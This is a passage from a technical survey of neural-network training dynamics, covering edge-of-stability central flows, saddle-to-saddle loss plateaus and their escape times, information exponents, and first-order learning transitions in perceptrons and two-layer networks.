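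Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, asked whether catapults account for the difference. They repeated the analysis of the two-layer linear network under the standard scaling and found that squared loss still diverges when the learning rate is above order $1/n$. The kernel is of order $n$ in this scaling, so with $\eta\propto1/\sqrt n$ the product $\eta\lambda$ grows as $\sqrt n$ and soon passes 4. They also ruled out a second explanation, that weight updates and neuron activities become less correlated in wider networks. In a transformer, these correlations hardly depended on width even after 2,000 batches.

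The proposed explanation is the loss function. Classifiers and language models generally use cross-entropy, which converts the raw outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct answer. Its error signal is the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the raw outputs can become very large without destabilising the rest of the network. With a squared loss, the error signal grows with the output, so a large output causes an even larger correction.

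For networks of width $n$ with at least two hidden layers, Haas and colleagues prove that training with cross-entropy has a stable infinite-width limit at learning rates between order $1/n$ and order $1/\sqrt n$. At $1/\sqrt n$, the raw outputs grow as $\sqrt n$, but the activities and gradients do not diverge, and the hidden layers learn features however wide the network is. At larger learning rates, the hidden activities diverge too. In experiments with simple networks and GPT-style language models, training entered the regime where outputs diverge but activities remain stable under cross-entropy, but not under a squared loss.

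Yang and Hu's division of limits into those with a fixed kernel and those with feature learning does not cover this limit, because it assumes that the outputs stay finite. The result for this limit also weakens the objection that the standard scaling removes feature learning in wide networks, at least for networks trained with cross-entropy. But the proof keeps the number of steps fixed as the width grows, so it does not describe the late part of a long training run.

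### The edge of stability

Catapults happen early in training, when the learning rate is too large for the initial curvature. The curvature can also rise during training until the learning rate is too large for it. The sharpness $S$ is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, which is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In 2021 Cohen and four co-authors reported that when gradient descent uses all the training data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. They named this regime the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

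Cohen and colleagues show the process for a small Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, trained with $\eta=0.01$. Its sharpness reached $2/\eta=200$ around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss rose. Before training could diverge, the sharpness fell below 200 and the oscillation died down. This cycle repeated, and around step 3,600 the second-largest curvature also reached 200. Over longer periods, the loss continued to fall. Nobody has yet fully explained why the sharpness rises to begin with.

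Damian, Nichani and Lee explained why it stops rising by expanding the loss to third order instead of the usual second. Suppose the weights oscillate around a central point $\bar\theta$ and are currently displaced by a distance $x$ along the direction $e$ of greatest curvature. The gradient there is

$$\nabla\mathcal L(\bar\theta+xe) \approx \nabla\mathcal L(\bar\theta)+xS\,e+\frac{x^2}{2}\nabla S.$$

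The middle term causes the oscillation and changes sign whenever $x$ does. The last term depends on $x^2$ and always has the same sign, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger oscillations lower the sharpness faster, which makes the oscillations shrink.

An expansion around $\eta=0$ cannot describe this regime, because $\eta S$ is about 2 along the direction of oscillation, and the series for the decay rate diverges there. Making $\eta$ smaller does not help, because it raises the threshold $2/\eta$, so training reaches the edge of stability later or not at all. One extension of the modified flow uses complex numbers, which can represent a weight that changes sign at every step, but Cohen and colleagues report that it still fails to track gradient descent at the edge of stability.

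### Averaging over the oscillation

Cohen and colleagues gave up on following each jump and modelled the average path instead. When one averages the gradient over the oscillation, the term in $x$ cancels and the term in $x^2$ remains. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, the average path obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\Big[\nabla\mathcal L+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S\Big].$$

To find $\sigma^2$, they used the observation that the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$. Setting $dS/dt=0$ leaves only one possible value:

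$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla\mathcal L)}{|\nabla S|^2}.$$

The resulting equation is called a central flow. It is equivalent to gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. When the sharpness is below this threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. When several curvatures reach the threshold together, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$ and describes the oscillations in all the corresponding directions.

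The central flow also predicts how far the measured loss lies above the loss at the centre of the oscillation. In a direction with curvature $2/\eta$, the average difference is $\frac12\cdot\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\sigma^2=\sigma^2/\eta$. The loss along the central flow never increases, so the temporary rises in the measured loss come from the oscillation.

The derivation assumes that the oscillation is fast compared with everything else, that a third-order expansion describes the loss well enough, and that only the average size of the oscillation matters in the long run. It takes the value $2/\eta$ from experiments and does not explain why training stays there. It also applies only to training on all the data at once, so it leaves out the noise from small batches, which can carry a network over a barrier between two solutions.

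The researchers tested the central flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a more recent design for sequences. The image models were trained on 1,000 small pictures, and the sequence models were trained to sort short lists of numbers. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow, and much closer to it than to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the oscillations, even when individual jumps looked erratic. A version for RMSProp, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, also worked, though somewhat less accurately.

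The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and very large spikes can make it depart from the actual training path. It is usually less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared loss, and it often fails for networks with ReLU, whose derivative jumps. These limits are serious because cross-entropy, ReLU and small batches are all common in practice. The tests also used small networks, because the central flow takes far more computation than ordinary training. Even so, its success across such different architectures is good evidence that the average path is predictable where an expansion in $\eta$ fails.

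### A small parameter for the central flow

A good match in experiments does not make an approximation controlled. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looked for a limit in which the central flow becomes exact. He assumed that the loss has a steep-sided valley with a gentle slope along its floor, and he let the slope shrink relative to the steepness of the sides. His simplest example has two weights, $p$ across the valley and $q$ along it:

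$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12(q+p)\,p^2-\nu\,(p+q),$$

where $\nu$ is the small parameter. On the valley floor, where $p=0$, the sharpness is approximately $q$. Each step changes $q$ by $\eta(\nu-\frac12p^2)$. While $p$ is tiny, $q$ rises steadily and the valley gets narrower. Gradient flow would let $q$ grow forever. Gradient descent starts to oscillate once $q$ passes $2/\eta$, and $q$ stops rising on average when the average of $p^2$ is $2\nu$. The formula for $\sigma^2$ gives the same value.

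Near the edge, the oscillation is approximately $p=\sqrt\nu\,(-1)^k a$ at step $k$, and the sharpness is $q=2/\eta+\sqrt\nu\,s$. With time measured as $\tau=\sqrt\nu\,k$, Berthier finds

$$\frac{da}{d\tau}=\eta\,a\,s,\qquad \frac{ds}{d\tau}=\eta\Big(1-\frac{a^2}{2}\Big).$$

The solutions of these equations are repeating cycles in which the oscillation and the sharpness grow alternately. For $\eta=0.3$ and $\nu=0.0001$, the weight $p$ changes sign at every step, a small cycle takes about 1,500 steps, and $q$ needs 100,000 steps to rise by 3. Berthier treats these as three separate timescales, as in singular perturbation theory. The central flow is the leading term and describes only the slowest timescale. The oscillations and cycles appear in the next term, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt\nu$.

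Dividing this loss by $\nu$ and multiplying the learning rate by $\nu$ leaves every step unchanged. The limit therefore shrinks the learning rate and steepens the valley while keeping the product of the learning rate and the steepness fixed, much as the joint limit in width and depth keeps $L/n$ fixed.

The equations also explain a difference that Cohen and colleagues saw in real networks. When only one direction is at the edge of stability, the cycles can settle to a constant oscillation, and in trained networks they usually do. When two or more directions are at the edge, there is generally no constant oscillation that holds all the curvatures at $2/\eta$, so the fluctuations persist.

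Several later models keep more detail than the central flow. *Rod Flow* (2026), by Regis and Chewi, treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and length. In *Edge Flow* (2026), Marion follows the midpoint by averaging the gradients on the two sides of the valley. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) shows that averaging the rod flow over the cycles gives the central flow. According to Berthier, these models are at best slightly more accurate than the central flow, because they reproduce the cycles but often get their size or timing wrong.

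Berthier's derivation is formal, meaning it finds each term of the expansion but does not prove that the series converges or bound the error. It also assumes that training stays, to leading order, in the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. This assumption can fail, as it did when Berthier removed the small sideways slope $-\nu p$ from his example and $p$ became exponentially small while the valley was still wide. The sharpness then rose well past $2/\eta$ before the oscillation was large enough to lower it, and by then the correction was so strong that training diverged. He conjectures that the central flow needs some small sideways disturbance, which noise or rounding errors could also supply.

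## Loss plateaus and the time needed to leave them

In Berthier's last example, a weight that had become almost zero took too long to grow back. Small weights also cause delays under gradient flow, which has no step size. At a saddle, the gradient is zero even though the loss can still fall in some direction, so a network that starts near one hardly moves at first. The loss stays on a plateau until the weights have grown large enough to affect it, and then it drops. Theorists can predict how the length of the first plateau scales in a fairly general class of deep networks, but they know much less about later ones.

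### The simplest plateau

Take a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, so that $f(x)=ab\,x$. Suppose the correct answer is $sx$ with $s>0$, and the inputs have variance 1. The loss is $\frac12(ab-s)^2$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

If both weights start at $\varepsilon$, they stay equal, and their product $u=ab$ obeys

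$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

This is the logistic equation again, whose power series in the starting value breaks down during the rise. The product starts at $u_0=\varepsilon^2$ and reaches half its target at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\Big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\Big).$$

For $s=1$, this time is 3.45 if $u_0=0.001$ and 6.91 if $u_0=10^{-6}$. Squaring the starting value doubles the plateau without lengthening the rise.

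The saddle is at $a=b=0$. Close to it, $a+b$ grows as $e^{st}$ and $a-b$ shrinks as $e^{-st}$, so the plateau lasts roughly $\frac1s\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the time $\varepsilon e^{st}$ takes to reach order 1. If the weights start with equal sizes but opposite signs, $a+b$ stays zero, so the network converges to the saddle and never leaves.

### Several modes, one after another

In 2014 Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli extended this solution to linear networks with many inputs and outputs. Their solution depends on the data through a matrix that records how strongly each output correlates with each input. The singular value decomposition of this matrix splits the task into modes, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength $s_i$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the starting weights line up with these patterns, each mode evolves independently according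 to the equation for $u$.

Suppose there are three modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.001$. They reach half their targets at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9, and the loss falls in steps from 10.5 to 2.5, then to 0.5 and finally to zero. On each plateau the network is close to a point where it has fully learned some modes and not begun to learn the others. These points are saddles too, so researchers call the process saddle-to-saddle learning. With a frozen kernel, each drop takes about as long as the wait before it. In this example, the waits grow in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while the duration of the drops stays the same.

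The assumption that the weights start lined up with the data is unrealistic. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) removes it for a network whose first layer starts with small random weights and whose second layer starts at zero. The network's internal directions line up with the modes within a time that does not depend on the size of the starting weights, and the loss stays at its initial value while they do. The modes then emerge in order of strength, each at a time of about $\frac{1}{s_i}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as in the aligned case.

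Martin and colleagues also let the number of modes grow in proportion to the input dimension. The strengths then fill a continuous range, and the many abrupt drops in loss add up to a smooth decline once learning begins.

### How depth lengthens the wait

Now replace the two weights with a chain of them. Suppose $r$ weights start at the same small value $\varepsilon$ and the product of all the others stays at 1. With $\Gamma$ for the correlation between input and target, each small weight $w$ obeys

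$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(\Gamma-w^r)\,w^{r-1}.$$

While $w$ is small, it grows at a rate of approximately $\Gamma w^{r-1}$. With one small weight, growth is steady from the start, and with two it is exponential. With three or more, even the second derivatives of the loss vanish at the saddle, and growth is slower than exponential at first. The table gives the time $w$ takes to grow from $\varepsilon$ to 1 under this approximation, in units of $1/\Gamma$.

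| Small layers | Time | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1-\varepsilon$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | $1/\varepsilon-1$ | about 100 | about 200 |
| 4 | $\frac12(1/\varepsilon^2-1)$ | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same scaling holds in nonlinear networks of any fixed width and depth. If the first $r$ layers start at scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at scale 1, the time to leave the first saddle is of order

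$$\frac1\Gamma\quad(r=1),\qquad \frac1\Gamma\ln\frac1\varepsilon\quad(r=2),\qquad \frac1\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}\quad(r\ge3).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, the average product of input and target. Width, total depth and the choice of activation function change only the constant factor. A ten-layer network with three small layers therefore stays on the plateau for a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, as a three-layer one does.

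The proof builds on a conservation law for linear networks. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant, so layers that start equally small grow together. A nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ breaks this law by an amount that depends on $z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a neuron's input. For tanh this is about $-\frac23z^3$, which at $z=0.1$ is less than 1% of $z$. Rawal and DeWeese show that the accumulated error stays small until the network leaves the plateau. Over the same period, the small layers change by at least their starting size, so an approximation that treats this change as a small correction fails even though the signals inside the network are still tiny.

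The theorem assumes gradient flow on a squared loss, a single output, and mean-zero inputs with limited extreme values. The activation function must be smooth, with $\sigma(0)=0$ and a positive slope at zero. This allows tanh and GeLU but not ReLU. $\Gamma$ must not be zero, and the untrained network's output must correlate positively with the target. Random initialization does not guarantee this last condition, and the two-weight example with opposite signs shows what can go wrong without it. A long plateau of this kind also requires initial weights well below the usual scale.

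Rawal and DeWeese ran simulations with one to six small layers. For each $r$, they measured the unknown constant at a single value of $\varepsilon$, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other values. They also computed $\Gamma$ from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A constant measured once on MNIST gave good predictions for both datasets. The predictions also remained good under ordinary gradient descent and with small batches, which the theorem does not cover.

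### Why several features leave together

The strengths 4, 2 and 1 produced three separate drops because the network had several outputs. Rawal and DeWeese found different behavior in a network with one output, where the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, each a function of the input along its own direction. Near the saddle, every neuron operates in the nearly linear range of its activation function, so the network responds only to the linear part of the target. With one output, that part is a single vector, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, however many features contribute to it.

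The network's correlations with all the features therefore grow by the same factor. If the features are perpendicular and have strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the correlations stay close to the ratio 3:2:1 once the network has grown well beyond its starting size.

Features can also cancel each other. For two equal features at an angle of 120 degrees, the sum of their vectors is as long as either one alone, so the network escapes no faster than it would with one feature. As the angle approaches 180 degrees, $\Gamma$ approaches zero and the predicted wait grows without limit. To test this, Rawal and DeWeese compared several single-number summaries of the target. Predictions based on $\Gamma$ were off by about 0.8% on average, while predictions that summed the strengths and ignored direction were off by about 49%.

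This result covers only the linear part of the features, and only until the first escape. The network still has to learn the nonlinear parts, possibly in stages.

### Two layers that train at different speeds

Small starting weights are not the only source of plateaus. In the model of Berthier and colleagues, the output weights start at order 1, and the small parameter is the ratio of the two layers' training speeds. Call this ratio $\delta$: the output weights train $1/\delta$ times faster than the input weights. The network has the mean-field form

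$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x),$$

where every $u_i$ has length 1. The target $\varphi(u_*\cdot x)$ depends on the input along a single unknown direction $u_*$.

Write $\varphi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the coefficients of the target and the activation function in Hermite polynomials of degree $k$. Each neuron then needs only two numbers, its output weight $a$ and its overlap $m=u\cdot u_*$ with the unknown direction. When the width and the input dimension are both infinite,

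$$\delta\,\frac{da}{dt}=\sum_{k\ge0}\sigma_k m^k R_k,\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=a(1-m^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\sigma_k m^{k-1}R_k,$$

where $R_k=\varphi_k-\sigma_k\langle a m^k\rangle$ is the part of degree $k$ that the network has yet to learn, and the angle brackets denote an average over neurons. The loss is half the sum of the $R_k^2$. All overlaps start at zero, because two random directions in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

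The perturbation is singular because setting $\delta=0$ would remove $da/dt$ and turn the first equation into a constraint that the starting weights generally violate. Berthier and colleagues instead solve a simpler equation on each timescale and join the solutions.

During the first timescale, which is of order $\delta$, the overlaps are still close to zero, so only the constant part of the target matters. The average output weight approaches $\varphi_0/\sigma_0$ exponentially at rate $\sigma_0^2/\delta$, and the differences between the neurons' output weights do not change.

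On the second timescale, of order $\sqrt\delta$, these differences begin to grow. If $\tilde a$ and $\tilde m$ are a neuron's deviations from the average, then

$$\delta\,\frac{d\tilde a}{dt}=\sigma_1\varphi_1\tilde m,\qquad \frac{d\tilde m}{dt}=\sigma_1\varphi_1\tilde a.$$

The starting values come from the end of the first stage: $\tilde m=0$, with $\tilde a$ unchanged at $\tilde a_0$. At an intermediate time such as $\delta^{3/4}$, both descriptions are valid and agree. For positive $\sigma_1\varphi_1$, the solution is

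$$\tilde a=\tilde a_0\cosh\frac{\sigma_1\varphi_1t}{\sqrt\delta},\qquad \tilde m=\sqrt\delta\,\tilde a_0\sinh\frac{\sigma_1\varphi_1t}{\sqrt\delta}.$$

The average $\langle am\rangle$, which determines how much of the linear part the network has learned, grows roughly as $\sqrt\delta\,e^{2\sigma_1\varphi_1t/\sqrt\delta}$. It reaches order 1 at

$$t\approx\frac{\sqrt\delta}{4\sigma_1\varphi_1}\ln\frac1\delta.$$

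The loss drops in a third stage, with time measured from this moment. To leading order, $\langle am\rangle$ follows the logistic curve. Afterwards a typical overlap is still of order $\delta^{1/4}$, but the output weights are of order $\delta^{-1/4}$, so their product is of order one.

For higher degrees, Berthier and colleagues kept only one part of the target at a time. The table shows the resulting predictions, with $\delta=10^{-6}$ and all unspecified constants set to 1.

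| Part of the target | Time of the drop | Length of the drop | Time and length at $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | 0.000001, 0.000001 |
| Linear | $\frac14\sqrt\delta\ln(1/\delta)$ | $\sqrt\delta$ | 0.0035, 0.001 |
| Quadratic | $\delta^{1/4}$ | $\delta^{1/3}$ | 0.032, 0.01 |
| Cubic | $\delta^{1/6}$ | $\delta^{1/4}$ | 0.1, 0.032 |

Even when one layer trains a million times faster than the other, the loss plateau before the network learns the quadratic part lasts only about three times as long as the drop in loss, so the loss curve has sharp steps only when the ratio of training speeds is extreme.

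Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved the predicted times for the constant and linear parts, including the factor $1/(4\sigma_1\varphi_1)$, assuming that all the coefficients $\varphi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are positive. For the quadratic part, they analysed only the beginning of the process, in a simplified system, and found that the parts already learned cannot be ignored. Although $R_0$ and $R_1$ are small by then, they multiply large numbers, and their effects are as strong as those of the quadratic part. In simulations, leaving them out made the quadratic growth start much too early. A small fraction of the neurons grew very large, while the others adjusted in a way that kept the constant and linear parts correct. The time could still scale as $\delta^{1/4}$, but the original argument does not establish this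 because it treats the quadratic part in isolation.

The step from infinite to finite width is also not fully justified. According to Gerbelot and Mourrat, existing error bounds justify the infinite-width equations on these timescales only if the width and input dimension grow exponentially with $1/\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$, ignoring constants, this requires about $10^{43}$ neurons. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough. When Berthier and colleagues trained networks with 10 and 50 neurons, the loss curves stayed close to the prediction, and were closer with 50.

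### Plateaus caused by high input dimension

In the infinite-dimensional equations, the linear part of the target immediately pushes the overlaps away from zero. If the target has no linear part ($\varphi_1=0$), a neuron that starts with zero overlap stays at zero forever. In a real network with $d$ inputs, a random neuron starts with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the length of the plateau depends on $d$.

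The cleanest case is a single neuron that already has the right activation function, $\sigma=\varphi$, and only has to find the direction $u_*$. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, its squared loss is $\sum_k\varphi_k^2(1-m^k)$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=(1-m^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\varphi_k^2\,m^{k-1}.$$

While $m$ is small, the nonconstant term of lowest degree with a nonzero coefficient dominates. Its degree is called the information exponent. The information exponent is 2 for the target $z^2$ and 3 for $z^3-3z$, but only 1 for $z^3$, because $z^3$ correlates with $z$.

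If the information exponent is $k$, the overlap grows as $dm/dt\propto m^{k-1}$, the same growth law as for $k$ small layers, with $1/\sqrt d$ in place of $\varepsilon$. At $d=10{,}000$ the starting overlap is 0.01, so the waits for $k=2$, 3 and 4 are again about 4.6, 100 and 5,000, in units that depend on $\varphi_k$. Larger starting weights do not shorten these waits, because the overlap depends only on the neuron's direction.

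Training on one example at a time makes the plateau last even longer. Each example moves the neuron mostly in random directions. With learning rate $\eta$, these movements shrink the overlap by about $\eta^2dm$ per step, while the useful part of the gradient increases it by about $\eta m^{k-1}$. At $m=1/\sqrt d$, the increase exceeds the shrinkage only if $\eta$ is below about $d^{-k/2}$. For $k\ge3$, gradient flow needs a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$, and dividing this by the largest workable $\eta$ gives about $d^{k-1}$ steps, each with a new example.

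Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved in 2021 that, apart from logarithmic factors, training in a single pass through the data needs on the order of $d$ examples if the information exponent $k$ is 1 or 2, and $d^{k-1}$ if it is 3 or more. For $d = 10{,}000$ inputs, ignoring constants, that is 100 million examples for $k=3$ and a trillion for $k=4$. Reusing examples can reduce these counts for some targets.

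The condition $\Gamma>0$ in Rawal and DeWeese's theorem corresponds to an information exponent of 1. For a target such as $z^2$ with Gaussian inputs, $\Gamma$ is zero and their formula gives no escape time. Berthier and colleagues' model also needs a nonzero linear part, which is why its timescales do not depend on $d$. In that case, they show that a number of examples proportional to $d$ can be enough to learn even the higher-degree parts, provided their predicted learning order holds. Training with a frozen kernel needs on the order of $d^\ell$ examples to learn a part of degree $\ell$. But the constant in Berthier and colleagues' bound grows faster than exponentially with $1/\delta$, so the advantage is clear only when $\delta$ is fixed and $d$ is large.

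### A failed series and a proved escape time

With three small layers and $\Gamma=1$, the approximate growth law has the solution

$$w(t)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon t}=\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2t+\varepsilon^3t^2+\dots$$

The series converges only until $t=1/\varepsilon$, almost exactly when the network leaves the plateau. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the weight reaches 0.1 at time 90 and 1 at time 99, but the first three terms add up to only 0.027 and 0.030 at those times. Each partial sum is a polynomial in $t$ and rises too slowly to match the weight.

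A plain series in $\delta$ fails for a related reason. If $t/\delta$ is held fixed as $\delta$ shrinks, the series describes how the network learns the constant part, but it misses the linear drop, which moves off to infinity in $t/\delta$. If $t$ is held fixed at a positive value, the series misses the drop because it has already happened by then once $\delta$ is small enough. The drop occurs at $t=\sqrt\delta\ln(1/\delta)$, which has no Taylor series around $\delta=0$, just as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon$ have none around $\varepsilon=0$.

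So no finite order of these series captures the drop at a fixed time. This does not make the drop unpredictable, because the escape time follows a proved law in the same small parameter. As with the logistic equation, the remedy is to let the time window move with the drop.

Gerbelot and Mourrat's proof is the more precise of the two. It approximates the infinite network with a relative error in the predicted path that shrinks as a power of $\delta$ through the linear drop. Rawal and DeWeese prove only that the escape time lies between two constant multiples of the formula. Their theorem predicts that halving $\varepsilon$ with four small layers makes the wait about four times as long, but finding the length of any particular wait still requires a calibration run.

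### After the first saddle

Both results concern early training. When a deep network leaves the first saddle, its small layers have grown mainly in one direction and may still be tiny in others. Rawal and DeWeese point out that, after further delays, the network could use those other directions to fit the nonlinear parts of the target. Their analysis no longer applies by then, because some weights are large while others remain small.

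ReLU networks need a different argument because they have no smooth expansion around zero. The argument in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) relies on scaling: multiplying all the weights of an $L$-layer ReLU network by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Near the saddle, the weights first settle into a direction and then grow along it. This growth takes time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for two layers and $\varepsilon^{-(L-2)}$ for $L > 2$, as in a smooth network whose layers all start small.

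The escape direction can be more complicated in ReLU networks than in smooth ones, where every layer that starts small grows mainly along one pattern. Bantzis and colleagues proved that the fastest escape from a deep ReLU network's first saddle has this form only approximately, and only in the later layers. They constructed a small dataset for which the first layer needs two patterns. They conjectured that training then visits a series of saddles at which the narrowest part of the network carries more and more independent signals, but they proved results only about the first saddle.

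Researchers have proved the whole sequence for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies later saddles in deep networks with ReLU-like activation functions. At these saddles, some neurons are active and the others have zero incoming and outgoing weights. A network that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, and the weights of the inactive neurons settle into a direction while remaining small, much as weights do near the first saddle. In experiments, training then left the saddle and approached another of the same kind. Kumar and Haupt could not prove this last step, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole training run as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

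Duplicate neurons create saddles too. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so gradient descent never separates them, and the network behaves like a smaller one. If their weights differ slightly, they can take a long time to move apart. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, examined a network with two tanh neurons and four weights, trained on noisy data. They expect training to pass saddles on a plateau and again near the correct solution before it ends by fitting the noise, though the full sequence is a conjecture even for a network this small.

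## Abrupt switches between competing solutions

A network near a saddle already has a direction that lowers the loss and only needs time to follow it. Abrupt changes can also occur when two separate solutions compete. A gradual change in the noise, the amount of data or the width can make the second solution more favourable than the first, and networks trained under the new conditions then reach the second solution instead. As the two-state example showed, an expansion around one solution does not describe the other. For a few networks, though, theorists have derived both solutions from the same equations and calculated where the switch happens.

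### Order parameters and kinds of transition

A useful order parameter for a neuron is the overlap $m$ between its weights and the direction the target depends on. It is near 0 if the neuron has learned nothing about that direction and near 1 if it has aligned with it. Suppose the probability of $m$ is proportional to $e^{-NS(m)}$, where $N$ is the system's size and $S$ is a smooth function whose shape depends on conditions such as the noise. When $N$ is large, $m$ is almost always close to the lowest minimum of $S$.

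At a first-order transition, a second minimum some distance away becomes the lowest, and $m$ jumps to it. At a continuous transition, the original minimum flattens and then moves. For example, $S=\frac12am^2+\frac14m^4$ has its minimum at zero when $a$ is positive and at $m=\pm\sqrt{-a}$ when $a$ is negative, so $m$ grows from zero without a jump. In a crossover, a single minimum moves quickly but smoothly, with no singularity even in an infinite system.

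All of these can look alike in a plot for one system size, so physicists compare several sizes. In the two-state example, the share of state 2 rises from 10% to 90% while $\delta$ changes by $4.4/N$, so a system 100 times larger switches over a range 100 times narrower. In the continuous example, the range of $a$ over which finite size blurs the transition shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so the same increase in size makes it only 10 times narrower. The width of a crossover eventually stops shrinking as $N$ grows. The distribution of $m$ also differs, with two separate peaks at a first-order transition but a single broad peak at this continuous transition. Researchers can apply the same tests to grokking.

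### Sudden generalisation in the perceptron

Physicists found a first-order transition in a learning problem around 1990. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes the simplest case, in which a student perceptron learns from $P$ examples labelled by a teacher perceptron. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs, and in this case every weight of both perceptrons is either $+1$ or $-1$. Noisy training runs until equilibrium, where the probability of a set of weights is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, with $E$ the number of training mistakes and $T$ the noise level.

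If the student's overlap with the teacher is $R$, it misclassifies a fraction $\arccos(R)/\pi$ of new inputs. About $e^{d\,s(R)}$ settings of the weights have that overlap, where $s$ is the entropy. When the noise is strong, the probability of $R$ is proportional to $e^{-dS(R)}$, with

$$S(R)=\frac{P}{dT}\,\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}-s(R),\qquad s(R)=-\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2}-\frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

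The first term favours students that make few mistakes, and the second favours overlaps that many settings share. When $P/(dT)$ reaches 1.69, the lowest minimum switches from a solution with about 30% error to the perfect solution at $R=1$. The poor solution remains a minimum until $P/(dT)=2.08$, so a student can stay stuck there for a while. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) reports that without noise the jump occurs at about 1.245 examples per weight.

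The jump occurs because these weights cannot change gradually. Flipping 1% of the perfect student's weights raises its error to about 6%, but only $e^{0.056d}$ settings lie at that distance. At the transition, the extra mistakes add a penalty of 0.108 per weight and the extra entropy offsets only 0.056 of it, so the perfect solution is a separate local minimum. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) compares this with a perceptron whose weights can take any value. In that case, the volume of students with error $\epsilon$ shrinks as $(\sin\pi\epsilon)^d$, which keeps the student some distance from the perfect solution, and this distance falls smoothly with more data. When $P$ is much larger than $d$, the error is about $d/P$.

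### Aligned and unaligned neurons

Modern networks have continuous weights, so a sudden switch in such a network needs a different cause. Rubin and colleagues found one in a two-layer network,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\mathrm{erf}(w_i\cdot x),$$

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function. The target depends on the input along one direction $w_*$. With $z=w_*\cdot x$, it is $z-0.3\,(z^3-3z)$, a linear part plus a cubic one.

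They trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and with random noise added to each step, until the distribution of weights stopped changing. The resulting distribution is the Bayesian posterior obtained by starting with a Gaussian distribution over weights (the prior) and updating it on data with measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

As before, the mean-field limit lets one treat the neurons one at a time. With many examples, one can also replace the sum over the training set with an average over all possible inputs. The remaining error then has the form $r_1z+r_3(z^3-3z)$, and the probability that a neuron has overlap $m=w\cdot w_*$ is proportional to $e^{-dS(m)}$, with

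$$S(m)=\frac{m^2}{2\sigma_w^2}-\frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{m^2}{D}\Big(r_1-\frac{2r_3m^2}{D}\Big)^2,\qquad u=\frac{P^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4dn}.$$

Here $D=1+2\sigma_w^2+2m^2$. Before training on data, the input weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$ and the output weights have variance $\sigma_a^2/n$. The values of $r_1$ and $r_3$ depend on how the neurons are distributed, so all the equations have to be solved together.

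The first term in $S$ penalizes larger weights, and the second rewards reducing the error. The control quantity $u$ sets the strength of this reward. Doubling the number of examples quadruples $u$, doubling $\sigma^2$ divides it by four, and doubling the width halves it.

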